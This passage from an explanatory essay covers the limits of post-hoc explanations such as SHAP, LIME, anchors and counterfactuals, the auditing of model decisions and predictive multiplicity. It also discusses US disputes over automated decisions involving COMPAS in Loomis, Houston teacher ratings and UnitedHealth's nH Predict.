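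*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, as in the example above. And if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up how steeply the output changes on the way from a baseline input to the actual one.

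Suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to judge whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. For any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct two models that both produce it, one in which the score rises with income for inputs close to the applicant's and one in which it falls. The auditor's chances of recognising each kind of model can't reliably add up to more than 100%, a total she could match by tossing a coin. The proof applies only to types of model flexible enough to include both versions, such as neural networks.

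A proof about the worst case might not matter much in practice, so they also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals. They changed one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted what the model did. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images. All the methods work for linear models, which add up a fixed multiple of each feature.

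In a paper last revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues extended these results to anchors and counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the decision alone left open. Decision trees reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions. SHAP explanations of these trees are not informative if the number of questions has no limit, but they are if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow. Collecting more explanations, however many, doesn't help.

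Counterfactuals pass the test if they are guaranteed to be the closest ones. The applicant then knows that with any smaller change she would still have been refused. Without this guarantee, an applicant who learns that two more years at her address would have been enough can't conclude that three would have been.

The test is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. An anchor with 95% precision fails it for complex trees, even though most people would find it informative that 95% of the people who satisfy the rule get the same decision. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future work. Their result matters most when a company offers an explanation as proof of how its model treats other people.

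### Checking explanations from the outside

Applicants who distrust a company's explanations could pool the ones they received and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many explanations they would need.

Their auditor sees a random sample of people, with each person's data, decision and explanation. She can't choose the people or try out new cases on the model. Each explanation has a region around one person and a simple rule that should match the model within that region. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who satisfies the anchor's conditions, and the rule is that they all get the same decision. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that the rule and the model disagree on more than a chosen share of the region.

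Testing one explanation requires decisions about other people it covers. In the simplified lending model, the anchor "has a debt on file" covers 10% of applicants, so a sample of 1,000 decisions should contain about 100 of them. If the lender approved 30 of those, the explanation is false. But if an explanation covers one applicant in a million, the same sample will almost certainly contain nobody it covers.

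Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define locality, λ, as the smallest share of cases that any one explanation covers. They prove that the number of decisions the auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ. With far fewer decisions, her estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for at least one model and set of explanations. They also describe a procedure that succeeds with about 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²) decisions, ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ is the share of disagreement she tolerates and ε is her margin of error.

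They use three nested spheres to show how small λ can get. All the data lie on the spheres, whose radii differ only slightly. The model puts the inner and outer spheres in one class and the middle sphere in the other. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere divides a ball around that point with a flat surface. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat surface to separate them, while a small ball contains hardly any data. Either the explanation is wrong about at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features.

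With three features, that is one case in nine. With 10 features it is one in 19,683, and with 20 it is one in about 1.2 billion, so the auditor would have to see about that many decisions before she could expect one other case in the region.

This is a constructed example, and a lender's data won't look like nested spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors can be checked in tables with few features, and expect checking to be hardest with images and other data that have very many features. SHAP falls outside their analysis because its values don't come with a region. Still, *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports their results for anchors. Even explanations that pass the check could mislead in other ways, because passing proves only that they match the decisions.

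The expert in CK's case proposed a check of this kind when he asked for a year of other people's scores. He also wanted her to have the formula, which makes a great difference because anyone who has it can calculate the score for any case.

### Access to the model

An auditor who can run the model can answer a question about one decision without examining many others. A single query was enough to establish whether the stranger's debt had changed the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach more generally, with the auditor first defining exactly what they want to know and then querying the model directly.

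Broader questions need more queries. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model ever uses a certain feature, such as postcode, which may stand in for race. She can submit random pairs of files that differ only in the postcode. If the postcode changes the decision in 1% of pairs, testing about 300 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one where it does. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to detect whether small changes to 10 features together can move the output by more than 1%. A computer can handle that many, though a person would struggle to, and the number rises exponentially with the number of features.

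Explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Yadav and colleagues prove that one closest counterfactual is enough to audit a linear model, because the smallest change that flips the decision alters every feature the model uses. Anchors don't reduce the number of queries in the worst case, though they helped considerably in experiments. These results assume that the company answers truthfully.

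Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a company that sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different, similar input. They trained detectors to catch these substitutions on about 1,000 small models and tested them on other models. Detectors given only the yes-or-no decision did no better than chance, however many queries they had. Detectors with access to the raw score and the model's internal calculations averaged about 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

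They found the opposite when the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger detector helped most, and internal access added little. This makes sense because a group gap depends on many outputs, while a single output contains almost no sign of whether it came from the input the auditor submitted. These were small models with five inputs, so the exact numbers won't apply to a bank's model. But an auditor who needs to verify one decision has a stronger case for seeing inside the model than one who only wants to compare groups.

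Another reply is to use models that people can read, which avoids the problem. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models and not on explanations added afterwards. The simplified lending model is an extreme case, since its whole logic fits into a table of four scores that people can understand without SHAP. Günther and colleagues' results also support using simple models, because the explanations they studied become reliable mainly when the model is simple.

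Readable models don't remove every difficulty. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that certain kinds of explanation may take a computer prohibitively long to find, even for models reputed to be interpretable. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models are often more accurate, which matters to applicants too. An auditor must also establish that the model she is reading is the version that made the decision, so she still needs the decision record.

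### What local explanations are still good for

Günther and colleagues think local explanations have some use. Developers use them to explore data and find bugs, where a wrong lead wastes an hour of work and is exposed by the next test. An auditor can also use them to find leads. If an attribution ranks an unpaid debt first, she knows which entry in the file to check first.

A value far from zero is better evidence than one near zero. If a model ignores a feature, filling it in never changes the average score, so the version of SHAP described above gives it exactly zero. A value clearly above or below zero therefore means that the model uses the feature somewhere, provided the software has calculated the value accurately. For a feature such as race, that may be enough for an investigator to open an inquiry. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, as the attacks on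 SHAP and the income example show.

Counterfactuals have the advantage that anyone with access to the model can check them, as the auditor did by deleting the stranger's debt. The result holds for that one change to that one file, however complicated the model is.

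## Whether an explanation can show that a refusal was wrong

An accurate explanation of a lender's model may not help a refused applicant get the decision reversed. If the lender tells her that it would have approved €8,000 instead of €10,000, she can borrow less, but she hasn't learned anything that suggests refusing her the €10,000 was a mistake.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the last two aims start from opposite assumptions. A rejected loan applicant who changes her circumstances to get a better result, which computer scientists call recourse, accepts that the lender was right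 to refuse her as she was, while an applicant who contests the refusal says the lender should have approved her already. In their view, researchers have worked out recourse in detail and neglected contesting, and the usual explanations do little to help people contest a decision.

### Wrong about her, or wrong given her data

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is wrong about the person if she would have repaid. The bank can't know this in advance, so it relies on an estimate and accepts some mistakes. A refusal is wrong given her data if the true chance of repayment among people with the same data is above the bank's threshold for lending.

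If 100 applicants have identical data and 65 of them would repay, a bank that requires a repayment probability of at least 0.70 will refuse them all. Every refusal is correct given the data, even though the bank is wrong about the 65 people who would have repaid.

Neither definition covers a complaint that 0.70 is too strict or that the bank shouldn't consider some fact. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, which matters for the later discussion of discrimination.

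### An error somewhere nearby

They distinguish four things that an applicant might be able to show, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest:

| What is wrong | Their name for it | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision misjudges the person | Normative contestability | Facts the model didn't consider |
| The decision misjudges what her data justify | Epistemic contestability | Wrong input data, or disagreement among equally good models |
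| The model decides wrongly about some file close to hers | Somewhere contestability | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with common sense |
| The model's estimate is off for some file close to hers | Somewhere inaccuracy | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

The bottom two rows contain the explanations that companies are most likely to give. People are supposed to compare them with common sense and object when the two conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit records. It refused an applicant who requested 1,344 in credit, but would have approved a request for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for slightly more would help, and requests this similar should surely get the same answer. If so, one of the two answers is wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal.

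A constructed counterexample, put here in lending terms, shows how this can happen. Each applicant has a number x between 0 and 1, which is also her true chance of repaying, and the threshold is 0.5. The model's score is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 scores 0.40, and the lender refuses her. In a counterfactual explanation, the lender truthfully tells her that at 0.26 she would have scored 0.52 and got the loan. She and the person at 0.26 are similar, and refusal is the right decision for both because their chances of repaying are far below the threshold. The mistake is therefore the approval of the person at 0.26.

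A conflict with LIME can prove even less. At x = 0.60, the model's score falls as x rises, although the true chance of repayment goes up. LIME correctly shows the score falling, so the applicant knows that the model has the relationship backwards there. Yet the model correctly approves everyone with x between 0.50 and 0.70.

Common sense can also be mistaken. A lender has good reason to refuse someone of 17 and approve someone of 18, and a very high income sometimes comes from unstable self-employment. Any rule with a cut-off, even a perfect one, treats some nearly identical people differently, so an applicant just below the threshold should expect a close counterfactual. The German example is more suspicious because the change also goes in the wrong direction. The example came from a deliberately overgrown model that was right about only 68% of test applicants, in data where 70% were good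 risks. An oddity like this is a good reason for someone at the bank to read the file, but it doesn't settle what they should decide.

### Wrong data and overlooked facts

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal by the lender's own standards. The most straightforward is evidence of wrong input data, such as the stranger's debt. The applicant has to prove the true facts and show that they change the result. To show that the result changes, she needs what-if access, which lets her run the model on a limited number of inputs she chooses. Their proof makes the strong assumption that the model decides correctly when its data are correct, but a lender can hardly reject this while relying on the model. The argument would still work if the model were right only about her corrected file.

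According to the AI Incident Database, a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He found an error in one of the inputs, but couldn't explain how much it had mattered because the company treated the weights as proprietary. Running the program once more with that input corrected could have shown how much the error changed his score.

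The second kind of evidence is a fact missing from the model's data. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts and a version history, and a professor will take them into account even if the detection software can't. An applicant who presents such a fact accepts that the decision was right given the data but argues that the new fact makes it wrong. This is usually the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision was wrong about the person.

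Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that the best possible model makes no more wrong decisions, on average, when it has more information. But this holds in general only if the threshold is 0.5. Suppose 100 applicants look identical and 75 would repay. A bank with a threshold of 0.70 approves them all and makes 25 mistakes. New information then splits them into two groups of 50, with 45 people who would repay in the first and 30 in the second. The bank now refuses the second group, and its mistakes rise to 35: 5 bad loans and 30 refusals of people who would have repaid. The bank is still better off by its own standards, because a threshold of 0.70 implies that a bad loan costs more than twice as much as a lost customer. So there is still reason to consider new evidence, but more information doesn't always mean fewer people are wrongly refused.

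It can also be hard to show how much a new fact matters. The bank has no model that includes it, so the applicant must argue that it raises her chance of repaying enough to cross the threshold. Unless the fact is decisive, like the student's drafts, she will probably need statistics about other people.

### When equally good models disagree

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, meaning disagreement about one person among models that perform equally well overall. It arises because the data don't settle every choice in building a model. Some choices are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. If the lender retrains with different ones, it gets a different model that is about as accurate.

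Suppose the lender builds 100 such models and runs them all on one applicant's file, and 62 refuse her while 38 approve her. Given her data and the threshold, only one answer is right. If she should get the loan, 62 models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't, 38 are. Either way, at least 38 of the 100 are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a lower bound, θ, on the chance that a model built in this way is wrong about her:

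θ = min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.38, 0.62) = 0.38

The bound assumes that her data are correct and that the lender's model is a random draw from the same process as the other 100. It also assumes that the lender has no good reason to think its model is better. With 100 models, the estimate has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

The proof takes the right answer as fixed and establishes how often a randomly drawn model would miss it. It doesn't follow that this refusal has at least a 38% chance of being wrong. The applicant already knows that the lender's model refused her. Her refusal is wrong only if approval was the right answer, and the count of models doesn't show how likely that is.

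If approval is the right answer for 20% of people with a 62–38 split, then 20% of the refusals in this group are wrong, and so are 80% of the approvals. A randomly drawn model is wrong 43% of the time (0.62 × 0.20 + 0.38 × 0.80), which satisfies the bound, but a refused applicant has only a 20% chance of having been wrongly refused. To replace the assumed 20% with an estimate, the lender would need repayment records for many people with similar splits, which is population-level evidence.

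The bound also doesn't depend on whether most of the models approve or refuse her. It would still be 0.38 if 62 approved her and 38 refused, although she would then have a much better argument for getting the loan.

A lender could almost eliminate the disagreement without learning anything more about whether she would repay. Suppose it replaces its model with a committee of 100 models that decides by majority vote. If each model has a 62% chance of refusing her, about 99 out of 100 committees would refuse her. The bound for the committees would then be about 0.01.

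The 100 runs do show that her result depended on an arbitrary choice. This is instance-level evidence, because it comes from her own file and identifies something that would have changed the decision. How the lender should respond depends partly on why the models disagree. If all the scores are between 0.69 and 0.71, she is a borderline case and either decision is defensible. If they range from 0.40 to 0.90, the models give unreliable scores for people like her, and the lender should ask her for more information.

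### How often models disagree about a person

This argument can help only people about whom the models disagree. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how many such people there are in Catalonia, whose prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built 78 new models from records of about 17,500 releases. The models had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. When tested on 1,881 people released in 2019, two models picked at random agreed about 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold.

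For those 70%, the bound is zero. Among the other 30%, two models picked at random must disagree in about three cases out of ten to produce the overall rate of 9%. A split of roughly 82 to 18 would produce that much disagreement, so the applicant's 62–38 split is more even than most.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) reported higher figures earlier. On COMPAS data, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction from it for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one competing model disagreed with the best one. That count covers all competing models, while Singh and Castillo compared only the 78 they had built. Singh and Castillo's models also had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising someone's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, which may have reduced the disagreement. An applicant's bound therefore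 depends on which models the lender counts as equally good. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to draw these models at random, without looking at the applicant's data, which would at least prevent either side from picking convenient ones.

Singh and Castillo would resolve the disagreement by giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns. They call this a "built-in appeal", since nobody has to discover the disagreement and complain about it. Compared with single models of the same type, the policy cut the share of non-reoffenders classed as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders who were missed from 17% to 31%. The policy gives inmates the benefit of the doubt without showing that the harsher predictions were wrong. The case for favouring the individual is stronger in a parole decision than in a loan decision, where the lender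 would have to approve anyone whom at least one model approves.

### What a counterfactual can prove

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) expect less from an explanation. They distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision, and they require only the first. The odd German credit result might well meet that standard. Much of their disagreement with Freiesleben and colleagues comes from this choice. Both groups agree that a typical counterfactual explanation is not enough to get a decision reversed.

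Discrimination is a more substantial difference. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is another year of experience, but the company would also have hired him if he were white. The second statement can be enough on its own to justify demanding that the company revoke its decision, because race isn't a permissible reason, whether or not Kenji would have done the job well. The "error somewhere nearby" objection fails here because the wrong lies in how the company decided his case, not in an inaccurate prediction.

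But Kenji would probably never receive that statement, because a company would naturally report the smallest change. Checking one forbidden characteristic at a time isn't enough either. A black woman might still be refused if she were recorded as a white woman or a black man, and get an interview only if she were recorded as a white man. Three characteristics give seven combinations to check, and each additional characteristic roughly doubles the number. A model can also discriminate through a proxy such as postcode, in which case changing the recorded race doesn't change the decision.

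Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to be able to put their own questions to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar what-if access, but for a narrower range of complaints. Queries would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could copy the model or infer private information about other people. An applicant with only ten queries and no idea what went wrong could easily use them all without finding the problem.

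Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are the wrong tool for revealing errors in the data. If a bank has recorded someone's debt-to-income ratio incorrectly, it might send her a counterfactual about her savings, which would not reveal the error, so it is simpler to show her the record.

### Knowing the rule

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) defends a right to a different sort of explanation. Vredenburgh argues that people subject to institutions they can't realistically avoid, such as the welfare system, need to be able to influence the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. She calls this "informed self-advocacy". For this, people need to know the rules and the reasons for them, with experts available to help them free of charge. She doesn't usually require an account of what produced a particular decision, and she distinguishes her proposal from that of Wachter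 and colleagues on this point.

Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people in his position would have done nothing with the same evidence, because they wouldn't have known why the employer used the test or whether the reason was good. Huang and Grote add that a counterfactual about his test score wouldn't have been enough, because he also had to show that his illness had lowered the score and had little bearing on the work.

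Her best example is an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments. It spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half the year and nothing in the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight, including those when she was out of work and claiming benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without learning anything more about how the program had handled their own cases.

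This worked because the rule was simple and people had their own payslips to compare with it. For a more complicated model, Vredenburgh would accept a simplified description of the rules, and in some cases a somewhat inaccurate one. Such a description may help people plan, but someone near the threshold can't rely on it to show that the model treated her wrongly.

Other philosophers, including Karlan and Kugelberg in *No right to an explanation*, reject the right or most versions of it. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that people can learn what they want to know from complex models. If a bank refuses someone for having too short a loan history, she may want to know whether the bank values a long history as a sign of responsible borrowing or only because it tends to go with wealth. A model has no reasons of its own, and the bank often keeps its reasons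 secret. Taylor would instead judge automated decisions by their outcomes, but admits it's unclear how well this would serve each purpose of an explanation. It would serve some well, because outcomes can show that a lender consistently favours the rich, but good overall results wouldn't correct an applicant's file that wrongly lists a stranger's debt.

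## A prison sentence, a teacher's rating and a nursing stay in US disputes

Someone can correct every error in her file, rerun the model and still object that she is being judged by how other people behaved. US courts have heard versions of this objection from a man facing prison, from schoolteachers and from patients in nursing facilities. In each dispute, a program compared one person with many others, and the courts had to consider how far a decision about that person could rest on the result.

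### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the program that also played a part in the decision to deny Glenn Rodríguez parole. COMPAS rates people from one to ten on their risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

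The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide whether a judge may consider such scores.

Loomis complained that he couldn't check his scores because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, keeps the weights secret. The court replied that his report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and that he could have challenged any wrong answer. The right to challenge wrong answers is much weaker than the right the CJEU later gave CK. Like Rodríguez, Loomis could have pointed to a false answer but couldn't have shown how much it had raised his score.

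He also argued that a sentence based on group data violated his right to an individual sentence. The court accepted much of this. COMPAS compares a defendant with people who have similar records, and Northpointe describes this in its guide as predicting how groups behave. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence. But the court held that a judge who weighs the scores along with other facts about the defendant can still give an individual sentence, and has more information for doing so.

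It therefore allowed the scores within limits. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must include a warning to the judge that the scores identify high-risk groups, "not a particular high-risk individual", and that nobody had yet tested the program on a Wisconsin population.

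The lack of a Wisconsin study is a serious gap. A New York study had found the scale for general reoffending accurate enough, but only a study in Wisconsin could show how often people with high scores reoffend there. Without one, the judge could not check Loomis's own scores and had no local evidence about people like him.

The limits are also hard to apply consistently. The court bars judges from using scores to decide who goes to prison, but lets them use a low score as a reason to keep someone out. If two offenders are similar except for their scores, the one with the low score may avoid prison while the other doesn't, which is hard to reconcile with the ban.

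Loomis lost because the sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. At sentencing, however, the judge had named the COMPAS scores among his reasons. Nobody can test his later statement, because he had already seen the scores.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". Lawyers for both sides had few answers when the justices asked how the tool worked, and the court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

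### Ratings that nobody could recompute

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much a teacher had contributed to her pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated it by comparing her pupils' progress with the state average. SAS then divided the estimate by its standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance. A teacher whose result was below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories.

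Dividing by the standard error reduces the effect of bad luck on teachers' ratings but doesn't eliminate it. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 90 of 4,000 exactly average teachers would still fall below −2 by chance.

A teacher could lose her job over a low score. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas decided which of their claims could go to trial.

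Only one of the teachers' claims could go to trial, and it concerned procedure. Under the US Constitution, a public employer can't take away a protected job without due process, which includes explaining its reasons in enough detail for the employee to show any error. SAS treated its program as a trade secret. The district didn't check the scores, and it conceded that teachers couldn't recalculate their own. The teachers' expert couldn't either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had.

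Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. An appeals court found this unfair, even though the controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director. Smith thought the teachers also needed a way to test their own results.

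A decision record containing only one teacher's data would not have been enough to reconstruct her rating, because SAS calculated all the scores together. A mistake in one teacher's records could change everyone's ratings. The district had told teachers that it couldn't correct a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter all the others.

Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had correctly applied its own formula to the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the formula measured good teaching. One of their experts agreed that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". So a loose statistical connection was enough to justify the rating system, but it didn't excuse the district from letting a teacher check the calculation that could end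 her career.

Smith didn't want to force SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals over value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

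Loomis and the teachers were both scored by secret programs, but the scores carried different weight. Loomis's sentencing judge said COMPAS had made no difference to the sentence, whereas Houston had made low scores an official ground for ending a contract. The Wisconsin court was satisfied that Loomis could see his scores and correct the answers behind them, but Smith also wanted teachers to be able to verify the result.

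### Who decided to end a nursing stay

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public health insurance for older Americans. When a member moves from hospital to a nursing facility, the insurer decides how long to pay for the stay. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients to forecast how long she will need care.

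In November 2023 patients and their families sued, alleging that UnitedHealth had used these forecasts to refuse care. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In 2025 a judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed two based on the insurance contract to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court must decide whether they did.

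UnitedHealth wanted to establish first whether the nH Predict program had replaced doctors in the cases of the patients named in the lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota explained in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) that it had refused because the questions about those patients were too closely connected to the questions about everyone else. It ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended ending care.

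The company doesn't have to disclose the source code or the underlying data, because the court wasn't persuaded that they matter to a claim about the contract. Unlike the Houston teachers, who needed to recompute a score, these patients need to find out who made a decision. A training manual or a staff target could reveal more about that than the formula would.

The court also cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the company may have changed other things at the same time. The rate also can't show which patients' files a doctor properly considered.

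One of the plaintiffs' theories of damages avoids that problem because it doesn't require proof that a particular denial was medically wrong. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review process they had paid for. As in the Uber case, the alleged fault is in the procedure.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members. The court expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may change, because the judge has since let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose later deadlines, according to the September docket entry in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth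 Group Inc* (2026). The defence is that courts can't award damages if that would mean second-guessing prices a company has filed with its regulator.

Since January 2024, federal regulations have required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use software to help predict the length of a stay, but may not end care on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. If the program forecasts 17 days for a woman with a broken hip and she still can't get out of bed unaided on day 17, the insurer has to consider that, however accurate the program is on average.

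The lawsuit began before this Medicare rule applied, and the surviving claims concern the contract, so a verdict may not settle whether UnitedHealth's practice would satisfy the rule.

### Why a 90% reversal rate isn't a 90% error rate

The best-known number in the case comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, which Zachary (2026) reports in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* instead presents the plaintiffs' claim as the algorithm having "a 90% error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes posts that spread the same phrase in September 2026.

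The two figures would match only if the denials that people appealed were typical of all denials. According to the complaint, roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed and 20 would fail. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, we would not know whether the other 99,800 denials were right. Anywhere from 180 to 99,980 denials could be wrong, which is an error rate between 0.18% and 99.98%.

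Patients with a strong case and a doctor willing to write a letter are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But some of the sickest patients may have excellent cases and be too weak to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the information available at the time, because the patient may have sent in new records.

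To estimate the error rate, an auditor should draw a random sample of all denials and have independent doctors review each file. The office of the inspector general of the US health department has done this for Medicare Advantage more broadly. For a 2022 report, its reviewers examined a random sample of 250 refusals to approve care in advance and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In a 2018 report, the office found that insurers had reversed 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed, but that only about 1% of denials were appealed.

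These studies covered different years and somewhat different kinds of denial, and neither measured nH Predict. Still, 13% is far below 75%. Even 13% would be a serious error rate for decisions about medical care, and the reviewers could calculate it only by studying patients' records one at a time.

### Who wins in court

Court cases are selected in a similar way to appeals, which makes Stewart's count of them harder to interpret. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the challengers had access to evidence about how the system had treated them or others. Among the cases that had ended, the challenge succeeded in 1 of the 11 without such access and in 101 of the 109 with at least partial access. The one success without access concerned a mass lockout from unemployment benefits in California, which the state reversed under political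 pressure.

The quality of the explanation seemed to matter much less than access to evidence. People with access to evidence won more than nine times out of ten, whether the organisation had explained its decision well, badly or not at all. In four cases people had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and they lost all four.

Stewart says these figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. A strong case may also persuade a judge to grant access. The way Stewart gathered the cases probably also widens the gap, because many come from published enforcement actions, where a regulator had investigative powers and had already obtained a settlement or finding.

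Stewart also classified every case alone, and no second person checked his judgments. Two weeks later he reclassified 50 of the cases and gave the same answer about access in 47. Some of his classifications are debatable. The list of cases contains 14 finished disputes without access, not 11, apparently because it counts three failures that the main text describes as having had access. It also puts Loomis in the no-access group, although Stewart's definition of partial access includes seeing one's own risk score, which Loomis did.

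The Houston case isn't on the list and doesn't fit the pattern well, because the teachers' claim was based on a lack of evidence. They won the right to a trial by proving that they couldn't check their scores.

Still, the study suggests that people who can't examine how a system treated them rarely make much progress in court, even with a good explanation. We don't know how often they would win if they could examine it, for the same reason that successful appeals don't show the error rate of all denials.

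### The gatecrasher

Even if Loomis had known every weight in COMPAS, he could still have objected to being judged by other people's behaviour. Philosophers of law have debated this problem since L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. The organiser issued no tickets and has no witnesses, so he picks one spectator and sues him for the price of admission.

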